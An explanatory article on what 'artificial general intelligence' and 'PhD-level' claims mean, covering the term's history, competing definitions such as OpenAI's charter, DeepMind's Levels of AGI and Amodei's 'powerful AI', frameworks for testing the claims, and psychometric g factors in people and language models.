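# "General intelligence" and "PhD-level": what claims comparing AI with people mean, and how they could be tested

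## Where does the term "artificial general intelligence" come from?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could do most kinds of mental work about as well as a person, not only the kind it was built for. Definitions disagree on how broad its abilities must be, how strong they must be, and whom to compare it with. A handful of researchers began using the phrase around the turn of the century. Building AGI is now the declared goal of several of the world's richest companies, which also describe their systems as performing "at PhD level".

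On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. It is not obvious which definition he meant. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) gave the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes from another reporter. A week later the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, examined his claim and a similar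 one by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), said that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

A claim that an AI system has "artificial general intelligence" is hard to confirm or refute, largely because the term has gained new meanings over time and kept its old ones.

### From general problem solving to single tasks

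The aim of building a machine with general intelligence is much older than the term. The researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 worked from the conjecture, quoted in part in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, that people can describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This conjecture doesn't restrict the machine to one task. Soon afterwards, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program they named the General Problem Solver. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce that difference. If something blocked the operation, removing the obstacle became a new, smaller goal. The same procedure worked for a proof in logic and for a puzzle with discs and pegs. But a person had to write out the states and operations of every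 new problem by hand, and larger problems had more possible steps than the computer could handle.

Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong. Funding agencies cut their support in the 1970s, and although money returned in the 1980s, confidence collapsed again at the end of that decade. By the 1990s most of the field had turned to single tasks, such as recognising speech or playing chess, where researchers could measure their progress and companies could sell the result. Such systems are usually called "narrow", and IBM describes them as intelligent only within their own domains. One example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which could only play chess.

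People who kept to the old aim damaged their reputations. Ben Goertzel, one of them, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in those years was considered "a nutcase".

### Strong AI, and the need for another name

The term "strong AI" was available for the old aim, but it already had a different meaning. The philosopher John Searle had introduced it in 1980 for a thesis about minds that he argued against. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel paraphrases it as the claim that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it really has one. This thesis doesn't directly concern what the system can do. A program might run a factory better than any manager without experiencing anything. It would then have the ability that AGI researchers want, but it would not be an example of strong AI in Searle's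 sense. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil nevertheless used "strong AI" for something close to what people now call AGI, and the phrase still has both meanings.

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about the arms race prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. It deals mainly with weapons that self-replicating molecular machines might one day produce in enormous numbers, but also presents AI as a second route to the same danger, a war economy that runs without workers who get tired or refuse orders. By advanced AGI, Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and could take over from a human mind at almost any stage of industrial or military work. His examples range from running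 a mine to planning a battle. The systems need not be modelled on the brain, be "conscious", or have any other competence their work does not require. His criterion is whether they can replace people at such work, which is very different from Searle's question.

The paper made little impression on AI researchers, and a few years later they arrived at the same term independently. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, with the working title "Real AI", on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but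 accepted it because he thought the alternatives were worse. He objected to "strong AI" partly because of Searle and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built a rather strong chess program.

He also liked that the term echoed *g*, the statistical factor psychologists use to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. But he had reservations about the term that became central to later disputes. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has an entirely clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

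Even this small circle defined the term in different ways. The website Globaia quotes two early definitions. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur whom Goertzel had approached while gathering material for the book, described a computer system that matches or exceeds the real-time cognitive abilities of "a smart, well-educated human", and left out physical abilities. Pennachin and Goertzel described a program that solves complex problems in a variety of domains and controls itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Gubrud had explicitly set consciousness aside, but a program with worries and feelings would have consciousness or something very like it. The new term was therefore less distinct from "strong AI" than the change of name suggests.

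Goertzel, who had accepted the phrase for want of a better book title, says the book came out in 2005, while IBM dates his popularising of the term to 2007. A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, brought the scattered researchers together in 2006, and from 2008 they held a conference every year. These meetings established the term among a small group of academics, but companies later made it famous. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it wrote of "human-level AI". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the passage as an example of the rhetoric that props up a vision of AI with supreme capabilities. OpenAI's later charter adopted AGI as the company's mission and defined it in economic terms. For some years AGI was also a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which gave the term financial consequences.

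### Breadth and level

The phrase mixes two quantities that are better kept separate: breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level, which is how well it does each of them.

Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and the first large language models. A calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any human but can do almost nothing else, so its level is superhuman and its breadth is minimal. A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and its developers usually train it further to answer questions, reason and use tools. The first ones were barely articulate, so their level was low. But their breadth was wide, because a single program would attempt almost any request that a user could put into words, which no calculator or chess computer had done.

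Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes from this that AGI has already existed for some years. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay, and he repeated it to Musser after the release of Astra. He argues that predicting the next word is a single task, like playing chess, but that to do it well across all kinds of text, a model must learn grammar and also a great deal about the world, which makes the range of things people can ask of it open-ended. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it also gains a much wider capacity. People with brain damage can lose their words and still do mathematics or play chess, which seems to count against this. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

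He may well be right about that, but his argument is only about breadth. Gubrud's systems had to be good enough to take over the work, and Voss's had to match an educated person. The models of 2023 would have fallen short of either level of ability, however many kinds of task they could attempt. Goertzel had made the same distinction years before, in a formal definition that separates the generality of an intelligence from its degree.

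In common usage, the distinction has largely disappeared. Many people who say AGI now mean artificial superintelligence, a machine far above the human level, as Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser. Others mean a conscious machine. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence", "AGI" and "strong AI" as synonyms, although the three ideas have different histories. It defines all three as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains.

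There are reasons for this beyond carelessness. Gubrud's definition already included "rival or surpass", and he explained why the two were hard to separate. A machine that only reproduced human intelligence would work without breaks or fatigue and have direct access to calculating processors and databases. Its owners could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years. Gubrud therefore reasoned that a machine that equalled people would probably surpass them. Uneven progress adds another reason to Gubrud's. Machines are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so if a machine must lose its last weakness to count as AGI, it will by then be superhuman at nearly everything else.

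Still, the confusion causes problems, as an exchange in November 2026 shows. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, answered that there were still no cars able to drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence in his post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), but the achievement under discussion was very high-level performance in mathematics. LeCun was pointing out a gap in the range of things AI can do. Both observations can be true. Legg was still speaking of AGI as something in the future. At the end of that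 month, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his probability of its arrival by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

### Raising the bar and lowering it

Defenders of AI have long complained that once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. This is called the "AI effect", and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with the short version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess is the standard example. For decades people had seen it as a showcase of human thought, but when Deep Blue won, critics replied that the machine had merely searched through an immense number of positions.

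The critics had a point, though. People had taken chess as evidence of general ability because human players seemed to need foresight and judgement that would be useful elsewhere. Deep Blue won without any ability that carried over to other work, so dropping chess from the list of evidence corrected a mistake about chess. The complaint has more force against someone who revises the list after every success and never says in advance what would be enough, because no result could change that person's view.

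AI companies now face the opposite accusation. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines with each advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase it. Siegler says that AGI has become a marketing term, and that Brockman used it as one because there was no downside. Brockman did tell reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which makes announcing AGI much less consequential than it once was. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for a standard set before the results came in, though it does not make the claim false.

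Ideally, there would be an operational test, a procedure with a stated pass mark, so that competent judges would agree on the result whatever they had hoped for. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems, and it need not define a score at which a machine counts as generally intelligent. Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

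Scores can also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions during a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. According to both the AGI Society and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, cautions that even saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI. The AGI Society concludes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

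## What do today's definitions of AGI say, and where do they differ?

Current definitions of AGI disagree about what a test should measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts them by what a system must achieve to qualify. This works better than sorting them by wording, because two definitions can both use the term "human-level" while one applies it to finished work and the other to how efficiently a system learns.

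### What each definition counts

Most short definitions of AGI are based on performance on tasks. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, described one that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", which makes learning part of the requirement. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, also required "resourcefulness and reliability" at least comparable to a person's. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions, including these three, before proposing its own. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much broader, formal measure that averages a system's performance over every computable task.

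Other definitions are based on paid work. The best known is in OpenAI's charter. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes an older one, the "employment test" of the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

A group of 33 authors defines AGI as a machine that matches a "well-educated adult" in every one of a set of mental abilities, so a high score in one ability cannot make up for a low score in another. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines it by how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Some critics offer no definition, because they think a single one is neither available nor desirable.

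A system can do very well by one of these measures and badly by another. For example, a program that had stored a good answer to every request an office worker will receive this year would replace much paid work. On Chollet's view, though, it would have shown almost no intelligence, because it never had to learn anything.

### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a program that needs a person to direct each step. Matching humans is not enough, but a system can fall short at some of the work and still qualify. The comparison covers only work that somebody would pay for.

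Morris and colleagues see two advantages in this definition: it ignores how the machine works inside, and economic value offers a possible measure. But they point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no obvious price, although they may show up indirectly in sales of books or films. They also worry that a system creates value only once somebody uses it. If only realised value counts, the date of AGI depends partly on regulators, because the law may reserve some jobs for people even if a machine is technically able to do them.

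Conversely, Aguilera Briones notes that a machine may displace workers because it is cheap and runs at a large scale, without matching anybody's thinking. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that a definition built on economic value treats other work as less important. For example, looking after one's own parents would not count, although the same care from a hired nurse would.

In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to judge how close the rival is to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and the charter includes no procedure for measuring that.

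Other descriptions of AGI are much looser than the charter's. When the charter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summarised the aim as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* similarly describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording mentions neither autonomy nor work, so a system that only answered questions could fit it without meeting the charter's definition.

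### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, drew six principles from the definitions they reviewed. A definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works. It should cover both breadth and performance. It should require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should be based on what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life. Finally, a definition should describe several stages, because a single threshold would hide most of the progress towards AGI.

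The paper's grid follows from these principles. The columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. The rows rank performance, mostly by percentile. A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the comparison group. The placements of systems in the grid date from the paper's early versions, and those for language models describe the models as they were in September 2023.

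| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
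| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

To earn a rating in the general column, a system must reach the required performance on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at writing short essays and simple programs but only Emerging in mathematics, factual accuracy and most other things, so their overall rating was Emerging AGI.

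The grid also shows some of the disagreement between older definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived corresponds to the Emerging level. Legg's and Shanahan's definitions fit Competent AGI best. Morris and colleagues match the charter's threshold of replacing labour with Virtuoso AGI, two levels above Competent. People holding these three views could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

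However, the percentiles look more exact than they are. From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. Yet the paper rates the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which is a comparison with everybody and a far easier standard to meet. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also mixes the two groups. It defines AGI as median human ability on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the Competent level, which is based on skilled adults. The two standards differ greatly for a task like programming, which the median human cannot do at all.

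Breadth is even less settled. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or fix the proportion a system must pass. They expect that proportion to be very high but below 100%, since individual people fail at many tasks too. They leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They suggest a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks, and would accept a system as general once its remaining failures were too rare or specialised to matter in practice. Showing that a system is not AGI is much easier, since testers need only find things that people can typically do and it cannot.

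Some critics also object to excluding physical tasks. Morris and colleagues say that most definitions focus on mental tasks and that robots lag behind, though they accept that physical skill makes a system more general. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart reply that physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones, and that ranking mental tasks higher is a value judgement. LeCun's complaint that machines still cannot drive everywhere counts against a claim of AGI only if the definition includes driving.

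DeepMind rates autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Under this definition, a company could build an AGI and choose to use it only as a tool. OpenAI's charter differs by including autonomy in its definition of AGI.

### Grades of breadth and "powerful AI"

Two columns are a crude measure of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know the degree. Below their five grades is a null value for systems that can do nothing in any domain:

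- **G.1:** one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, is here.
- **G.2:** a family of related tasks. Waymo's self-driving car is here, because driving combines many tasks with a common structure.
- **G.3:** several domains that draw on different abilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both here.
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains.
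- **G.5:** all human cognitive tasks in every domain.

The two chatbots have the same grade even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher for autonomy and for the complexity of the goals it can pursue, so the scale measures breadth separately from other kinds of progress. It still depends on a standard of performance, because an agent reaches G.4 when it operates "successfully" in most domains, and somebody has to decide how well it must perform to count as successful. G.5 differs from G.4 in requiring "all" domains rather than "most", two words that definitions of AGI use almost interchangeably.

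Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" where most people would write AGI, as EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024) noted. He repeated his six-part definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can use everything a remote worker can, including a keyboard, video and the internet, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together.

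Amodei's definition is far more specific than the charter's, and it sets a much higher level than that of the median adult. It also mixes ability with quantity. The number of copies depends on how much computing hardware the owner has, so the same model might count as powerful AI in one company's data centre but not in a smaller one. Quantity matters for Amodei's purpose, which is to identify the point at which AI endangers civilisation. He summarises that point as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and a single genius would worry him much less. But the number of copies is irrelevant to whether a machine is generally intelligent.

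### What short definitions leave out

Amodei's definition is long because it fills in details that a one-sentence definition omits. At least five of them can change the verdict.

Definitions of AGI differ in which people they compare AI with. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes three senses of the term. In the weak sense, AGI has ability at the average human level. In the partial sense, it has expert ability at most tasks but limited autonomy. In the full sense, it can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level, on its own.

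The tasks that a definition of AGI covers may or may not include physical work, unpaid work and learning over a long period. Someone who picks the tasks after seeing the results can usually find some that support the conclusion they want.

A comparison between a person and an AI should specify which tools each can use. Morris and colleagues point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative, because real drivers have them. The AI's tools also affect the result, as when Astra scored differently on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses.

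**How much can the system cost?** A system might draft better contracts than a lawyer but cost ten times as much. It would outperform her, but few clients would replace her with it.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether the machine must act unprompted. Some require it to manage a long task by itself. Others don't mention this, so a judge cannot tell whether a good answer to a carefully written request is enough to qualify.

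The charter's definition is a good one to try this on. Suppose, with invented figures, that desk work accounts for 60% of all wages and physical work for 40%. Suppose also that a system outperforms people at 70% of the desk work, measured by wages, and at none of the physical work.

If "work" means desk work, the system outperforms people at most of it (70%) and passes that part of the definition. This reading is plausible. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, so Morris and colleagues think it probably did not mean to include robotics. If "work" means all paid work, the share is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, and the system fails.

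The result also depends on autonomy. If the system needs a person to set up and check each step in half of the desk work it does well, it does only 35% of desk work well on its own, so it fails even on the narrower reading. The system is the same under every reading, and each reading is a fair interpretation of the charter's words, so two people can both quote the charter and sincerely disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

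### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones's framework, DAF-AGI, is meant to make such choices explicit. It assesses only whether independent judges could use a definition to settle a public claim. The definition needs a test on which competent people would agree and a breadth requirement that nobody can narrow after seeing the results. It must also make clear what autonomy it requires, name its standard or comparison group, and keep the same meaning over time. The framework rates the definition high, partial or low on each of these five criteria and does not add up the ratings.

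| What counts | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work (the charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Place on a grid (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Profile of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

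The view that AGI needs no definition rates low on having an agreed test, and the other criteria do not apply to it. A separate audit of authority covers who wrote each definition, who gains from a verdict that AGI has been reached, who certifies that verdict, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. The former AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows why these questions matter.

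Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim is a reconstruction of an argument that was common between 2023 and 2025, though nobody is on record as having said exactly this. The evidence comes from the same period.

Whether the claim held depended on the definition of AGI. Under a performance definition, it could hold if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labour on a large scale. Levels of AGI had placed the systems it assessed at the Emerging level. The profile of mental abilities did not support the claim, because the systems had serious weaknesses in long-term memory. Chollet's approach did not support it either, because the best competition entry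 of 2025 had solved only 24% of a set of puzzles that people find easy. Systems have changed a good deal since then, so these verdicts should not be applied to Astra.

Beating a well-educated adult at many separate tasks is easier than matching that person across the whole range of mental abilities. The claim relies on the easier achievement, but the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests the harder one.

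The main weakness of the exercise is that a single author chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says that nobody has yet tested whether independent scorers would agree. The charter's rating for autonomy gives some reason to doubt that they would. It is only "partial", on the ground that the charter's position can be inferred but is unstated, yet the charter's definition begins with the words "highly autonomous". Another scorer might raise the rating to "high", or keep it for a different reason, such as the vagueness of "highly". The framework is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a ranking.

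### The effect of wording on forecasts

Definitions also affect predictions. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about two milestones. One is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is full automation of labour, which concerns every occupation. In an older edition of the survey, cited by Aguilera Briones, the forecasts gave a 10% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance of full automation until 2116.

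The 69-year gap between these dates is hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Perhaps a question about tasks makes people think of writing or programming, while a question about occupations makes them think of nurses and plumbers. Whatever the reason, a headline saying when "experts expect AGI" could be off by decades because of which question its writer picked.

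Forecasts differ because of who makes them as well as how they word their definitions. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though possibly much further. That can't be compared directly with the survey, because powerful AI needs no body and has to excel only in most relevant fields. But he also wrote that if progress continued at its exponential rate, AI would be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. This is very close to the survey's first milestone, and his date is still much earlier. Amodei sees his company's unreleased models, which most researchers do not. He also runs a business that benefits when people believe him. A fair comparison of two forecasts would have to use the same definition for both.

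### Should researchers drop the term?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim. They say the shared term creates an illusion of agreement, so people never argue about what they want to build. They also say that pursuing AGI encourages bad science, because almost any experiment can seem to support a vague hypothesis, and researchers can present an exploratory finding as if they had predicted it.

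Their next objection is that money and prestige often determine who chooses the goal. They give as examples the charter's economic definition and the chase for top benchmark scores. They also list eight meanings "general" has had in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can take in, and its success on material it wasn't trained on. A developer who promises a "general" system can put off saying which of these matters and for whom. They propose instead pursuing a number of specific goals by different methods, with more disciplines and communities involved in choosing those goals.

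A goal can guide people without being exact. Newell, Shaw and Simon had no agreed definition of general intelligence, but aiming for it led them to look for a method that worked on more than one kind of problem. Some AGI researchers have defended their work in roughly this way. In a 2012 paper discussed in *Unsocial Intelligence*, Adams and colleagues conceded that a complete measure of AGI was practically impossible and offered their requirements as a convenient starting point for collaboration.

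Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues would accept part of this. They think a disputed term can still be useful. Privacy and fairness are disputed too, and the disputes help those ideas adapt to new circumstances. But they object to using "AGI" as though it were undisputed, and they credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding that mistake.

The reply is convincing for choosing a direction of research, where a rough idea of the goal is often enough and a mistake wastes some time. It is much weaker for an announcement that AGI has arrived, because that claim needs an exact definition of AGI.

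Replacing the term "AGI" would not remove the difficulty. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year focus less on AGI than the charter did. But OpenAI still uses the term in *Our principles*, where it expects to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems. Amodei uses "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", but a judge would still have to decide which fields are relevant, how many of them count as "most", and how to tell whether a machine is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

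## Is any intelligence general?

Most definitions of AGI use people as the model of general intelligence and differ on how closely a machine must match them. LeCun rejects that starting point. On a podcast in late 2025, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He said people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems beyond them, as Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reported.

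Whether LeCun is right depends on what "general" means. Psychologists use it for a pattern in many people's test scores. In Legg and Hutter's mathematical theory, it means success across a very wide range of environments. In LeCun's dispute with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, it means the capacity to take up any task. A machine could be general in one of these ways but not in the others.

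### The pattern behind g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single quantity, *g*, explains why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures. It also appears in other animals, including orangutans, dogs and deer, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

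An invented example shows how a statistician gets from scores to *g*. Suppose a few hundred people take four tests, and their scores correlate as in the table. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise together in exact proportion, and 0 would mean that neither helps predict the other.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
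| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

If each score depends on one shared quantity plus something specific to that test, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their "loadings", where a test's loading is its correlation with the shared quantity. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles, gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. The loadings of arithmetic and puzzles cancel out, so 0.64 is the square of vocabulary's loading, which is therefore 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory.

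These four numbers reproduce all six correlations. Arithmetic and memory, for example, should correlate at 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, and they do. Six arbitrary correlations would almost never fit so neatly, so a good fit is evidence for a single factor, though real data fit only roughly. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. The average share here is 43.5%, and Ilić and Gignac put the usual figure for people at 40 to 50%.

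Another common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the total variation in scores as possible, including variation peculiar to one test. It gives 57% for the same table. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable, although researchers often compare them.

This calculation depends only on differences between people. If everybody in the sample doubled their scores on all four tests, the correlations would stay the same and so would *g*. If everybody could do everything equally well, there would be no differences to analyse and so no factor, even though each person would be extremely versatile. Conversely, a hundred designs of pocket calculator would show a very strong general factor if the ones that were faster at adding were also faster at subtracting, multiplying and dividing, even though they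 could only do arithmetic.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) stresses to AI researchers that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many there are. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had already proposed using the term AGI in the same way, though hardly anyone who announces AGI means this. Under this definition, a population of quite weak models could have AGI if the models that were better at one task were usually better at the rest.

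*g* also doesn't show that people have a single general ability. Krakauer separates the correlations between test scores, which are very well established, from the theory that one mental capacity causes them. Spearman favoured "mental energy" as the cause, and others have suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain. But Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a different but overlapping sample of many small processes. They could also arise because developing one ability in childhood helps others develop.

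### One factor in language models

To look for a similar factor in AI, researchers treat each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Early results conflicted. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. But its sample had only 29 models, and comprehension correlated with the other two factors, at 0.51 and 0.43, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). A more general factor could therefore underlie all three.

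Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They removed near-copies, leaving 591, and used the models' scores on 12 tests in areas such as mathematics, history and common sense. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They had expected four narrower factors below the general one, but the statistical model with that structure failed. The version that fitted acceptably had a general factor accounting for 66% of the variance and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

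Test scores correlate more strongly for models than for people partly because of how the models were tested. Models do not get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions per test, which makes the scores more reliable and the correlations higher. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, because all of them used text and none measured spatial ability. The verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, which narrows the gap further but does not close it.

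Newer work also finds one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of rankings. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79).

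Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's index value into an expected score. Models released years apart can therefore be compared, even if the benchmarks that suited the older one are now saturated. The index shares a weakness with IQ. As *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out, modelling assumptions determine the index's intervals, so a rise of ten points near the bottom need not be the same improvement as ten points near the top.

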